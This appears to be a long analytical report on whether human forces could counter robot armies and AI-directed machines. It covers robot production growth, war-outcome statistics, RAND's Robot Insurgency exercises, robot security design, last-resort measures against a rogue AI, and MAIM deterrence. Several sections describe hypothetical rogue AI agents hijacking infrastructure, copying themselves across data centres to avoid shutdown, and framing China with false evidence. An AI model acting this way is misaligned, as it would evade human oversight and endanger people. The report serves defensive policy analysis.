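Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the second stage in two ways. The first asks how long existing factories and machines take to produce their own value. US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

They think very capable AI managers could make this doubling two to four times faster, so that it takes a year or less. But the calculation covers only manufacturing. Mines and power stations would have to grow too, and if they need more capital for each dollar of output than factories do, the doubling time would be longer.

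The second method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years because robots would need new factories and building quickly is expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

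They settle on a doubling time of about a year in their main text, but give "a few years" in the appendix. Both are much faster than the present rate. By their account, the number of robots most recently took six years to double. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years.

They also expect growth to accelerate. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. When robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

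#### From one million robots to the number of soldiers

The time needed to grow from one number of robots to another is:

years = doubling time × log₂(final number ÷ starting number)

The world has very roughly 20 million active-duty soldiers. Going from one million robots to 20 million takes about 4.3 doublings (log₂(20)).

| Assumption | Doubling time | Years to reach 20 million |
|---|---|---|
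| Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate | 1 year | 4.3 |
| Current US manufacturing, with no AI speed-up | 2 years | 8.6 |
| Main estimate, with only a fifth of output reinvested | 5 years | 22 |
| Most recent doubling of the world's robots | 6 years | 26 |

The starting number of robots matters less than the doubling time. With a one-year doubling time, starting with half a million robots instead of one million would delay reaching 20 million by only a year. If the doubling time fell to six months after the first three doublings, growing from one million to 20 million would take about 3.7 years instead of 4.3.

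There could plausibly be one million humanoid robots by around 2030. Smart Analytics Global expects annual shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to half a million by 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, the total over those five years is about 1.1 million. Most would be civilian machines in private hands, and they would be of little use for fighting if they still failed at most everyday tasks.

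#### Why an early lead would compound

Suppose two countries double their number of robots every year, but one starts with a million and the other with half a million. After four years they have 16 million and eight million. The gap has grown from half a million to eight million, although the leader still has twice as many.

The ratio also grows if each country learns only from its own production. Suppose a country's doubling time falls from a year to six months once it has eight million robots. The leader reaches eight million after three years and 32 million after four, when the other country reaches eight million. The leader's force is then four times as large, up from twice as large at the start. If the two countries' robots are equally good, the leader's force is 16 times as strong under Lanchester's square law, up from four times. Copying the leader's designs would narrow the gap, and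 the smaller country might also attack the factories before the gap became too wide.

#### Objections and replies

**Materials.** Critics point out that exploration and feasibility studies for a new mine can take more than ten years, and planning and construction another four. Davidson and Hadshar reply that slow construction need not limit growth, because more robots can build more mines at once. If the number of robots doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, each round of construction can include eight times as many mines as the last. They add that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. This record only partly supports their argument, since past economies usually grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to find substitutes.

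Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that use as much energy as a human body. That figure limits the final number of robots but has little bearing on how quickly anyone could build the power supply. According to one critic, a solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy needed to make another. A factory system powered only by today's panels also needs energy for everything else, so it would take more than a year to double. Better panels or other power sources could relax this limit.

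Governments could slow production by refusing permits or limiting the number of robots. The estimates assume no such delays, though Davidson and Hadshar accept that people may choose to stop building robots. They expect strong pressure to keep building, because abundant robot labour could end material poverty and because rival states would want the weapons. A government that feared falling behind might approve a factory in weeks when approval would normally take years.

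About 80% of today's output goes to consumption rather than to new factories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar assume in their calculation that all output is reinvested, and they concede that growth would be about five times slower if consumption kept its present share. A country at war could reinvest much more than usual, but people would still need food and houses.

**Supply chains.** A single missing part can stop a robot factory, as the magnet shortage did at Tesla. Davidson and Hadshar reply that existing factories could switch to making robots at first, and that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. This seems a fair reply for a country that already makes most of the parts. China already makes the magnets and installs nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. The United States would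 have to build or buy a magnet industry before it could double its number of robots without China's help.

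## How often the richer or stronger side has won wars

Some counts suggest that richer and larger forces often lose wars, which would make a lead in robot factories matter less. Beckley noted in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that several scholars have found that the side with fewer material resources won about half of all wars in the modern era. But Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked only at very unequal wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) and found that the stronger side won about 70% of them. The counts differ partly because researchers disagree about which wars to include and what makes a side strong.

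These figures are most relevant to robots operated by a human enemy. No data set includes an autonomous army, so any conclusion drawn from the statistics about AI-directed forces is an inference.

### Which disputes become wars

Beckley thinks the even record is weak evidence about how much resources matter, because wars are not a random sample of disputes. A country that is almost certain to lose usually gives in without fighting. When a weaker country does fight, it often has some other advantage, such as caring more about the outcome.

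Suppose there are 100 disputes, each between a stronger and a weaker country. In 60 of them the weaker country gives way at once. The other 40 lead to wars, and each side wins 20. A list of wars would show the stronger side winning only half the time, although it got its way in 80 of the 100 disputes.

Any future statistics on robotic armies would have the same problem. A robotic army with an overwhelming advantage might never have to fight, so its successes would not appear in a list of wars.

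Wars are also more likely when both sides expect to win, a point Beckley takes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Experts can badly misjudge how a war will go even when the weapons are familiar. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the best forecast of American losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. An autonomous force with no combat record would be even harder to assess, so people might fight one they had no chance of beating or give in to one they could have beaten.

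### Wealth per person and losses in battle

Beckley's own study is about how well armies fight, soldier for soldier, rather than who wins the war. He reanalysed data that Biddle and Long had used in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004). The data cover 381 battles since 1900, and researchers first compiled them for the US Army. For each battle, he calculated the loss-exchange ratio:

loss-exchange ratio = attacker's casualties ÷ defender's casualties

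A lower ratio means the attacker fought more effectively. Beckley found that the ratio fell as the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person rose. The relationship remained when he dropped extreme cases, counted only one battle a month between the same two countries, or used a separate set of two-country wars from 1898 to 1987.

Beckley's full regression covers 223 battles and gives a coefficient of −1.89 on the attacker's income share. This share is 0.5 when both sides are equally rich per person and 0.75 when the attacker is three times as rich. If Beckley used natural logarithms, as is usual, the richer attacker would suffer about 38% fewer casualties for each defender lost than an equally rich one, because e^(−1.89 × 0.25) is about 0.62. This is a considerable advantage, but a poorer defender could easily offset it with more soldiers.

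Biddle and Long had attributed democracies' success in battle to better-educated people, good relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces, and Western culture. After Beckley added income per person to their regression, education and most of the cultural differences no longer had a detectable effect, and democracies did somewhat worse than other countries of similar wealth. Countries with a recent history of coups still performed worse.

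The result is less secure than Beckley's summary suggests. He also measured development by energy use and by steel production per person. With the cultural variables included, neither measure had a significant effect, and two of the cultural differences became significant again. Rich countries tend to have educated soldiers and stable governments, so it is hard to tell how much wealth, education and stability each contribute. The full regression explains only 46% of the variation in loss ratios.

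#### Whether spending can replace development

Beckley concludes that military effectiveness "cannot be bought; it must be developed". Military spending per soldier mattered when he compared it only with income per person, but it had no detectable effect once he included all his other variables. Income per person still had an effect with those variables included.

His explanation is that a developed economy supplies things that are hard to buy quickly, including engineers, reliable factories, and managers who can run a supply system. In the mid-1930s, Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it entered the Second World War with biplanes half as fast as Allied aircraft and 3.5-ton tanks, while Allied tanks weighed 20 tons. A poor country that buys modern tanks may also lack the technicians and spare parts to keep them running. The engines of Soviet T-62 tanks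 reportedly wore out within 500 hours, so crews could rarely train in them.

Robots would weaken part of this argument. Software is easy to copy, so a poor army could in principle buy machines with the skill built in, although it would still need people to repair them. Beckley wrote in 2010 that modern weapons had become difficult to copy because they depended on satellites, sensors and command centres. That is still true of an advanced fighter jet but much less so of an FPV drone.

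#### How much numbers helped

The same regression gives a rough check on Lanchester's square law, which predicts that doubling the number of attackers would halve their casualties for each defender lost. Beckley found that troop numbers had no significant effect on the loss ratio. Even at the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, a two-to-one advantage would reduce the attackers' relative losses by only about 6% compared with equal numbers.

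This is closer to the linear law, under which the loss ratio does not depend on the size of either force. It is an imperfect test, because commanders may send more soldiers where they expect a harder fight, and the totals include many people who never had a target. But the result agrees with the low exponent that MacKay reports, and it weakens the claim that masses of cheap robots would suffer much lighter losses simply because there were more of them.

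A larger force can win even if it loses more soldiers than its enemy. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, followed by the question of what happens when the eleventh arrives. A side that can replace its robots within weeks may accept losing ten for every enemy soldier.

The loss ratio is also a poor measure of effectiveness in battles with robots. When Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyptsi without infantry, Ukraine could have lost any number of machines without suffering casualties. Comparing how long each side takes to replace its losses would be more informative.

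### Gross and net resources

A large economy can be weak if most of its output goes to keeping its own people fed and safe. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that standard measures such as GDP and military spending therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. He proposes measuring net resources, meaning what is left after a country has paid to police, protect and serve its people. Nobody has complete accounts of this kind going back two centuries, so he uses a simple substitute:

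power ≈ GDP × GDP per person

In 1850, Britain's GDP was about half of India's, but its income per person was four times as high. India was twice as powerful by GDP alone, but Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by income per person, makes Britain twice as powerful (0.5 × 4 = 2). That fits better with Britain's domination of India.

Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures. This is some of the best evidence that wealth helps decide conflicts, as long as researchers measure the right kind of wealth. But the formula is crude, because a country can be fairly poor per person and still dominate an industry that matters in war. Beckley thought net measures revealed China's weaknesses, but they would not account for its lead in magnets, drones and industrial robots.

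The distinction between gross and net resources could be very important for machine forces. A robot workforce needs power and repairs but no schools, pensions or food. Davidson and Hadshar put consumption at 80% of output. At that rate, a robot economy that consumed nothing could put as much into weapons and new factories as a human economy five times its size. So people might have a much larger economy than an AI-directed force and still be unable to outspend it. This is speculative and applies only to an AI that already controls a working industry.

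### How armies use their forces

Stephen Biddle, who doubts that drones have revolutionised land war, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that standard measures of military strength are "no better than coin flips" at predicting outcomes. In his theory, how an army uses its forces, called force employment, matters more.

Modern weapons kill soldiers who move in the open, so a successful army has to reduce its exposure. Biddle calls the methods for doing this the modern system. Soldiers use cover, hide and spread out. Small units move independently while others fire to suppress the enemy, and infantry, armour and artillery support one another. Commanders defend in depth, keep reserves, and concentrate forces at chosen points while holding the rest of the front thinly.

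His cases include Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, in which British forces had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a deep, well-prepared defence. In Operation Michael in 1918, German troops with a much smaller advantage broke through a badly arranged British defence.

Beckley accepts that skill matters but objects to one of Biddle's statistical tests. Biddle found that several measures of material strength did not predict casualty ratios. Beckley replies that a casualty ratio reflects the quality of each soldier, while Biddle tested measures of total quantity, and there's little reason to expect a big army to have better soldiers. His objection seems right. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, since rich countries can afford the training that Biddle's methods require.

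Some of these methods should still work against robots. Cover and camouflage protect people from any weapon that has to find them, although thermal cameras make hiding harder. Covering fire, which keeps the enemy's heads down while soldiers advance, is less likely to work. It relies largely on fear of being hit, and a robot without that fear can keep shooting until something destroys it. Its operator or software may still pull it back, but only if the robot is worth more than the shots it would have fired. Soldiers trained to advance under covering fire could therefore suffer badly against cheap, expendable robots.

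### Wars between very unequal sides

Most of the battles in Beckley's data were between regular armies. Arreguín-Toft studied a wider range of opponents, including colonial resistance movements and guerrillas, in about 200 wars since 1800. He measured strength by armed forces and population. He included a war if the stronger side had at least a five-to-one advantage after he halved its resources to allow for its commitments elsewhere.

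The weaker side won about 12% of these wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and more than 50% after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft attributes this to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, as in an invasion or the defence of a border, while an indirect strategy uses guerrilla warfare or deliberate attacks on civilians to weaken the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won about 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won about 63% of the time when they used opposite kinds.

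He argues that a weak army loses quickly if it fights a strong one in the open. Guerrillas who avoid battle prolong the war, and a powerful country that expected a quick victory may lose patience. Guerrilla warfare became more common after 1945, so the two sides used opposite strategies more often.

The correlation is hard to interpret because nobody assigned strategies at random. A movement with mountainous terrain, popular support and foreign weapons is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and might have done well with a different strategy. Sides also change strategy during a war. In Vietnam, communist forces fought as guerrillas for years, but North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975 with a conventional army. A researcher who has to give the whole war one label, and already knows who won, could choose the label that fits the theory.

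#### What counts as winning

The figures also depend on how researchers treat wars with no clear winner. Suppose the stronger side wins 50 wars out of 100, the weaker side wins 30, and 20 end in a draw or a compromise. The weaker side's success rate is 30% if only outright victories count, 38% if researchers leave out those 20 wars, and 50% if they count them as successes for the weaker side.

Each choice can be reasonably defended. A guerrilla movement that survives may have achieved what it wanted. But a country can win nearly every battle and still fail politically, as the United States did in Vietnam. Those battles would count as successes under Beckley's loss ratio.

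A draw may be worth much less against machines. Insurgents can often settle for a compromise because the government would rather have peace than keep paying for the war. If an AI-directed force were doubling its robots every year, people who fought it to a draw this year would face twice as many robots next year. They would need either a decisive victory or an agreement they could verify and enforce.

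### Tolerance of losses

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) argues that countries with far greater resources give up because they usually have much less at stake than their opponents. Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States, so American survival never depended on the war. For the Vietnamese, the war was about who would rule their country. The stronger side therefore fights with limited means and argues at home about whether the war is worth the deaths and money. The weaker side can win without defeating the enemy's army if it holds out until the enemy's public or leaders want to stop.

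Arreguín-Toft objects that Mack's theory doesn't explain why weak sides so often lost in the nineteenth century, when colonial powers had just as little at stake. The theory may still explain how weak sides win when they do.

Robots could make it much harder for insurgents to win by getting a government to withdraw. Suppose a government values victory at 100 and thinks it has an even chance of winning, so fighting on is worth 50. If it expects further losses of 30 in money and 40 in soldiers' lives, it should withdraw. If robots replace the soldiers at no extra expense, the expected losses fall to 30 and the government should continue. The insurgents would then have to raise the material cost by two-thirds, from 30 to 50, to make withdrawal worthwhile.

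Governments can lose the will to fight for reasons other than casualties. Low stocks of interceptors, for example, reportedly made the United States more cautious about escalating against Iran. Robot operators can also die, and voters may object to the expense or to what the robots do. People fighting enemy-operated robots could still wear down the enemy's public and government, though probably more slowly.

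An AI-directed force might not grieve for lost machines or face elections that could force it to withdraw. It could still stop fighting if further losses threatened something it valued more than the territory at stake. But people might not know what it valued, and so could not tell how much damage would make it stop.

People would have the most at stake in such a war, which on Mack's theory should make them very determined. But determination helps a weaker side mainly by keeping it fighting long enough to exhaust the stronger one. It helps much less if the stronger side does not tire and can replace its losses.

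### Information from local people

States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became less and less likely to do so in the twentieth, even though their weapons improved enormously. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, attributes this mainly to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War. Mechanised armies, which move mostly in vehicles, are the closest historical parallel to robots in counterinsurgency.

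The explanation is that nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and got much of their food locally, which brought them into constant contact with local people. Soldiers in vehicles get their fuel and food from distant bases, so they see less of the population and learn less about who the insurgents are. As a result, they cannot reward people who cooperate or punish only those who fight. When they arrest or kill the wrong people, they may create new insurgents.

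Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1808 and 2005, measuring mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle. States were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, if they were foreign occupiers, or if their opponents had outside support. Rough terrain made no difference, although many people think it helps insurgents. They also compared two US divisions in Iraq in 2003–04 and found that the lighter 101st Airborne had more contact with local people than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division.

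#### Challenges to the finding

Mechanisation increased over the same period in which nationalism spread, empires became harder to defend politically, and insurgents acquired better weapons. Researchers can try to separate these causes with a statistical model, but because they coincided, some of the apparent effect of vehicles may be due to the other changes. The comparison in Iraq has a similar weakness, because the two divisions operated in different places under different commanders.

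Two later lines of research try to avoid these problems. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) used new data on mechanisation for 1989–2016 to test whether more mechanised armies killed more civilians, as one might expect if they could not tell insurgents from bystanders. It found no relationship. This is some evidence against Lyall and Wilson's explanation, but vehicles could also make soldiers safer and less quick to shoot, which might cancel out the effect of having less information.

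Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden instead used the rotation of US and British units through Iraq. When a heavy unit replaced a light one in the same district, the terrain and most of the population stayed the same, which made it easier to link a change in violence to the unit. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* summarises their conclusion that a unit's vehicles alone are a poor guide to its effect on violence. Researchers also have to consider how commanders use the unit, since soldiers with armoured vehicles can still patrol on foot. Biddle takes a similar view of conventional battles.

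The finding is therefore plausible but not settled. The newest of these data end in 2016, before cheap FPV drones became common, so none cover the full-scale war in Ukraine.

#### Whether machine forces would have the same problem

A robotic army would be much more isolated from local people. A ground robot does not buy bread in the market or hear rumours there, and residents may be less willing to approach it than a soldier. If Lyall and Wilson are right, an army that tried to govern a hostile city mostly with robots could lose control of it even if it won every firefight.

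However, machines can gather information in ways that a tank crew in 2003 could not. Drones can watch a street for days, and software can search phone records and recognise faces. Hijacked household robots might see inside homes. An AI could also talk to thousands of people at once in their own language and pay for tips. Cameras are better at showing where people go than why, so a force that relied on them would probably still make mistakes about who supported the resistance. It seems uncertain whether it would make more than human soldiers.

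The most important difference may be the force's goal. Counterinsurgents usually want to govern people, collect taxes and eventually leave, and they need cooperation to do so. An AI-directed force whose only goal was to protect some power stations and computers could keep everyone out of the area and attack anyone who entered. It would have little need to distinguish insurgents from civilians, and its inability to win people over might not matter. The record of mechanised armies therefore gives some reason for hope if the machines need people's labour or obedience, but very little otherwise.

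### Outside support

Lyall and Wilson's result on outside support fits many famous cases. North Vietnam received weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and Afghan fighters in the 1980s received them from the United States through Pakistan. Such support gives insurgents weapons they cannot make, and often a neighbouring country where they can rest and train. Some of the poor movements that beat rich states had a superpower paying for their weapons, so they did not win by themselves.

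People fighting enemy-operated robots could receive the same kind of help, as Ukraine has from Europe and the United States. They could also get it against an AI-directed force, if that force controlled only one region and other countries remained free to send drones, jammers and ammunition. If its machines were active in every country at once, as in the RAND scenario, potential supporters would need their weapons at home and no neighboring country would be safe. The weaker side would then lack an advantage that many successful insurgents have had.

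## Crisis exercises and plans for using force against AI-directed machines

If cars, drones and power stations began harming the people who used them, the government would have to decide what to switch off and what to attack, probably before it knew who was responsible. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises put participants in that position in a scenario that combines hijacked civilian machines with AI agents that act on their own.

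### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues held the four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a new group of 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former US officials. The third group had only one official among its 12 members, and the fourth was all officials.

The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They had to assume that technology, politics and known security weaknesses would be much the same 12 to 18 months later.

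The exercise had two turns.

- In the first, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them.
- In the second, a week later, officials learn that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

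#### Finding out who did it

The players first wanted to find out who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a crisis elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks.

These responses are very hard to combine. A government that wrongly blamed China could mobilise against a country whose help it needed. A capable AI might encourage this mistake by leaving evidence that pointed to Beijing. Players in all four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

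The players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen cyber defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that an attacker might have entered, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. They believed the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed to write such plans or carry them out.

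#### Switching machines off

All four groups wanted to shut down suspect machines and disconnect infrastructure before the attack reached it. But they did not know which machines were most vulnerable, what to disconnect first, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors and asked for something more detailed.

The government would also depend on the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are based abroad. A machine that an attacker already controls might ignore a shutdown command, so some players suggested building physical switches into the hardware. A physical switch would work for a delivery robot that someone can walk up to, but not for a drone in flight. Two groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A system that lets the authorities stop every car in a city would also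 be useful to a hacker, or to a government that wanted to stop a protest.

Players in every group asked for backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues also inferred from the discussion that the machines themselves need manual backups, which make a shutdown much easier to order. A water company whose staff can work the valves by hand can disconnect its computers and keep supplying water, while one without that option may leave the computers running too long.

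One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies.

#### Fighting back

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. Some players in every group expected to need AI for cyber defence and wanted a plan for developing it while under attack.

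Two groups discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players thought the threat might be serious enough to justify this. Others objected that vigilantes could destroy equipment needed for the recovery and increase the damage. The groups did not settle the question. Civilians may also be unable to tell a hijacked robot from one that is working normally.

#### How much weight the exercises can bear

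The players' doubts about current US capabilities are hard to weigh because Smith and colleagues do not say how many players shared them. The players' pessimism about a rogue AI also depends on how far the agents had spread, which the designers had decided in advance. Players who had caught the agents in three data centres might have been more hopeful.

The players also had little time to work out how a shutdown would function, since they had only two hours and no preparation. Their requests are still informative, because all four groups asked for one, including the group made up entirely of officials. The shared scenario may partly explain why they agreed, but a group of current and former officials would probably have known if a good plan for disconnecting infrastructure already existed.

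The exercises are therefore decent evidence that plans and capabilities are missing, but they provide almost no evidence about who would win. The designers wrote the AI's moves beforehand, so the players could not have defeated it in the first turn however well they played.

### Why a whole fleet could turn at once

The scenario requires thousands of machines to become dangerous at once, which ordinary faults would almost never cause. If each of 10,000 robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing dangerously on a given day, independently of the others, about ten will fail that day. But robots of the same model usually run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one may be able to use it against all of them.

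Vermeer and colleagues write in RAND's paper on robot catastrophes that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, like an employee who secretly works for an enemy and doesn't have to get past a guard.

Hijacked robots could also vastly outnumber the people sent to stop them. Suppose a million robots were hijacked at once, and 10,000 police and army teams could each disable 20 a day. The teams would need five days, even with no losses. If a shutdown command stopped 95% of the robots first, the teams could disable the remaining 50,000 in a quarter of a day. Conventional force may therefore be enough to stop the robots left after a mostly successful shutdown, but much too slow without one.

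#### Specialised robots

Vermeer and colleagues' main design principle is that a robot should have only the hardware and software its task requires. They adapt this from cybersecurity, where administrators remove functions a computer does not need. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A robot without the onboard computing power to run a large AI model would also be less useful to an AI trying to control it.

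General-purpose robots are both useful and dangerous because they can do many different tasks. A company that can buy one humanoid for ten tasks will not want ten specialised machines. Vermeer and colleagues accept that the benefits of most robots probably exceed the risks, and they would restrict a robot's capabilities according to where it works. For example, they would usually allow a cleaning robot in an office but keep it out of a military command centre.

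#### Security standards

Several proposals concern how robots receive instructions. A robot might accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, so that nobody could reprogram it by radio as it moved around a city. This would not help if the attacker had tampered with the manufacturer's update, because the charging stations would then deliver it to the whole fleet. Sending each update to 1% of the robots first would give the manufacturer a chance to notice something wrong, although malicious software could stay inactive until every robot had it.

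Another proposal is to block wireless signals from unauthorised sources and to require a secure channel through which people can take over a malfunctioning or hijacked robot. This emergency channel would be an obvious target, because whoever breaks into it can control every robot that obeys it.

Robots would also need a safe way to stop. A ground robot can often stand still, but a drone has to come down somewhere. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe area to await repair.

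#### Bans

Vermeer and colleagues would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots run by AGI for any civilian use. They also suggest that governments could prohibit factories that make and deliver hazardous materials with no human involvement, if the benefits do not justify the extreme risks. They worry most about robots that combine easy movement, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. Such robots would be economically valuable, so they propose careful regulation, with bans in some sensitive places.

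A ban would be difficult to enforce. Companies could follow its exact wording and still build something dangerous, malicious groups could ignore it, and inspectors could not examine millions of robots one by one. A country that restricted its own manufacturers might also import more robots from China. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid an economic cost, but that changing designs is easier now than it will be once robots are widespread.

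These remedies suit hijacked civilian robots, and many seem worth adopting even if AGI never arrives, because criminals could exploit the same flaws. They would be far less useful against robots built by a hostile state or by an AI with its own factories, because neither would install a switch that its enemies could use.

### Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread

Switching off robots also leaves the AI that directed them running. The news site Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers.

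Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which an AI is spreading around the world, threatens human well-being and the continuity of the US government, and may be able to survive without people to maintain it. The last condition would be hard to meet now, because data centres need people to run power stations and replace broken parts. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He examined three and found serious problems with all of them.

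The most destructive option, which goes well beyond conventional force, is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. The effect on computers is highly uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and large computing facilities may provide more. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting, and an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

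A global internet shutdown would be less violent but would still disrupt essential services. It would require organisations in many countries to cooperate or be brought under control. The internet has many alternative routes, and a capable AI might find or create more. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate the search for every copy without the internet.

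The remaining option is to release specialised software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy itself and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and remove the AI. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, but they are highly speculative. The software may need more independence to win than people can give it without risking losing control of it.

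Money might help with this last option. The rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered machines, while people could run their own software on whole data centres. Vermeer thinks that, if capability depends on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep people's software under control.

Removing every copy would be very hard. If there are 1,000 copies and people have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others, about ten will survive on average, and the chance of deleting them all is roughly one in 23,000. Ten surviving copies might be manageable if people had also taken back the robots, factories and data centres, but the copies could start spreading again if people restored the network too early.

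Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. But he excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He also excluded physical strikes on power and computing facilities, because he judged them hard to carry out globally. His pessimism about what one country could do alone is therefore weak evidence about what many countries could do together if each shut down the facilities on its own territory. He thinks advance planning could make such a response possible.

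### Threatening data centres in advance

Force might achieve more if states used it, or credibly threatened to, before an AI had copied itself around the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival used superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to gain a permanent advantage. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and fear of sabotage would make both hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

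*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses the same idea, lists possible attacks that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in more extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. Delaney's restatement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes the energy supply needed to train the most advanced models among the physical targets.

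A missile strike on a data centre would use conventional force against the infrastructure the machines depend on. But the people at the data centre would still control their AI, and the strike would be an attack on another state. MAIM is therefore a way to prevent an AI-directed force from coming into existence, and its success would be little evidence of whether soldiers could defeat one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and said countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Nate Soares told The Spectator that this should apply, as a last resort, even to a rogue state with nuclear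 weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares propose strikes to enforce a treaty, whereas under MAIM each state would act to protect itself from a rival.

#### When to strike

The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is clear because a country knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons. AI improves in many small steps, and two governments could sincerely disagree about which step was intolerable. MIRI adds that deterrence requires a level of progress that outsiders can monitor and stop before it leads to AI more capable than people.

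Monitoring is difficult because satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its computers have learned. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is greater than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A country that tracked only the number of chips could miss an important new algorithm or attack a data centre that was doing nothing dangerous.

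In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. The original proposal includes communication and verification between the rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also holds that states can improve visibility. Governments could, for example, agree on particular triggers and let inspectors check for them. This reply is reasonable but assumes considerable cooperation between states that are threatening to bomb each other's data centres.

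#### Hidden and scattered computers

A state that expected an attack could bury its data centres or divide its computers among many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that burying them would be costly. They would prefer states to build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. But a state determined to continue would have little reason to make its computers easier to hit.

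Even a successful strike may only delay a project. If an attacker destroys 80% of a rival's computing power and the rival can double what remains every year, it will be back where it started in about 2.3 years. If better algorithms also halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, the rival will regain its former capability in about 14 months.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about hardware and algorithms, and expects any such deterrence to be temporary. A delay can still be useful if governments use it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but it is much less useful if the rival spends it building an underground data centre that is harder to attack.

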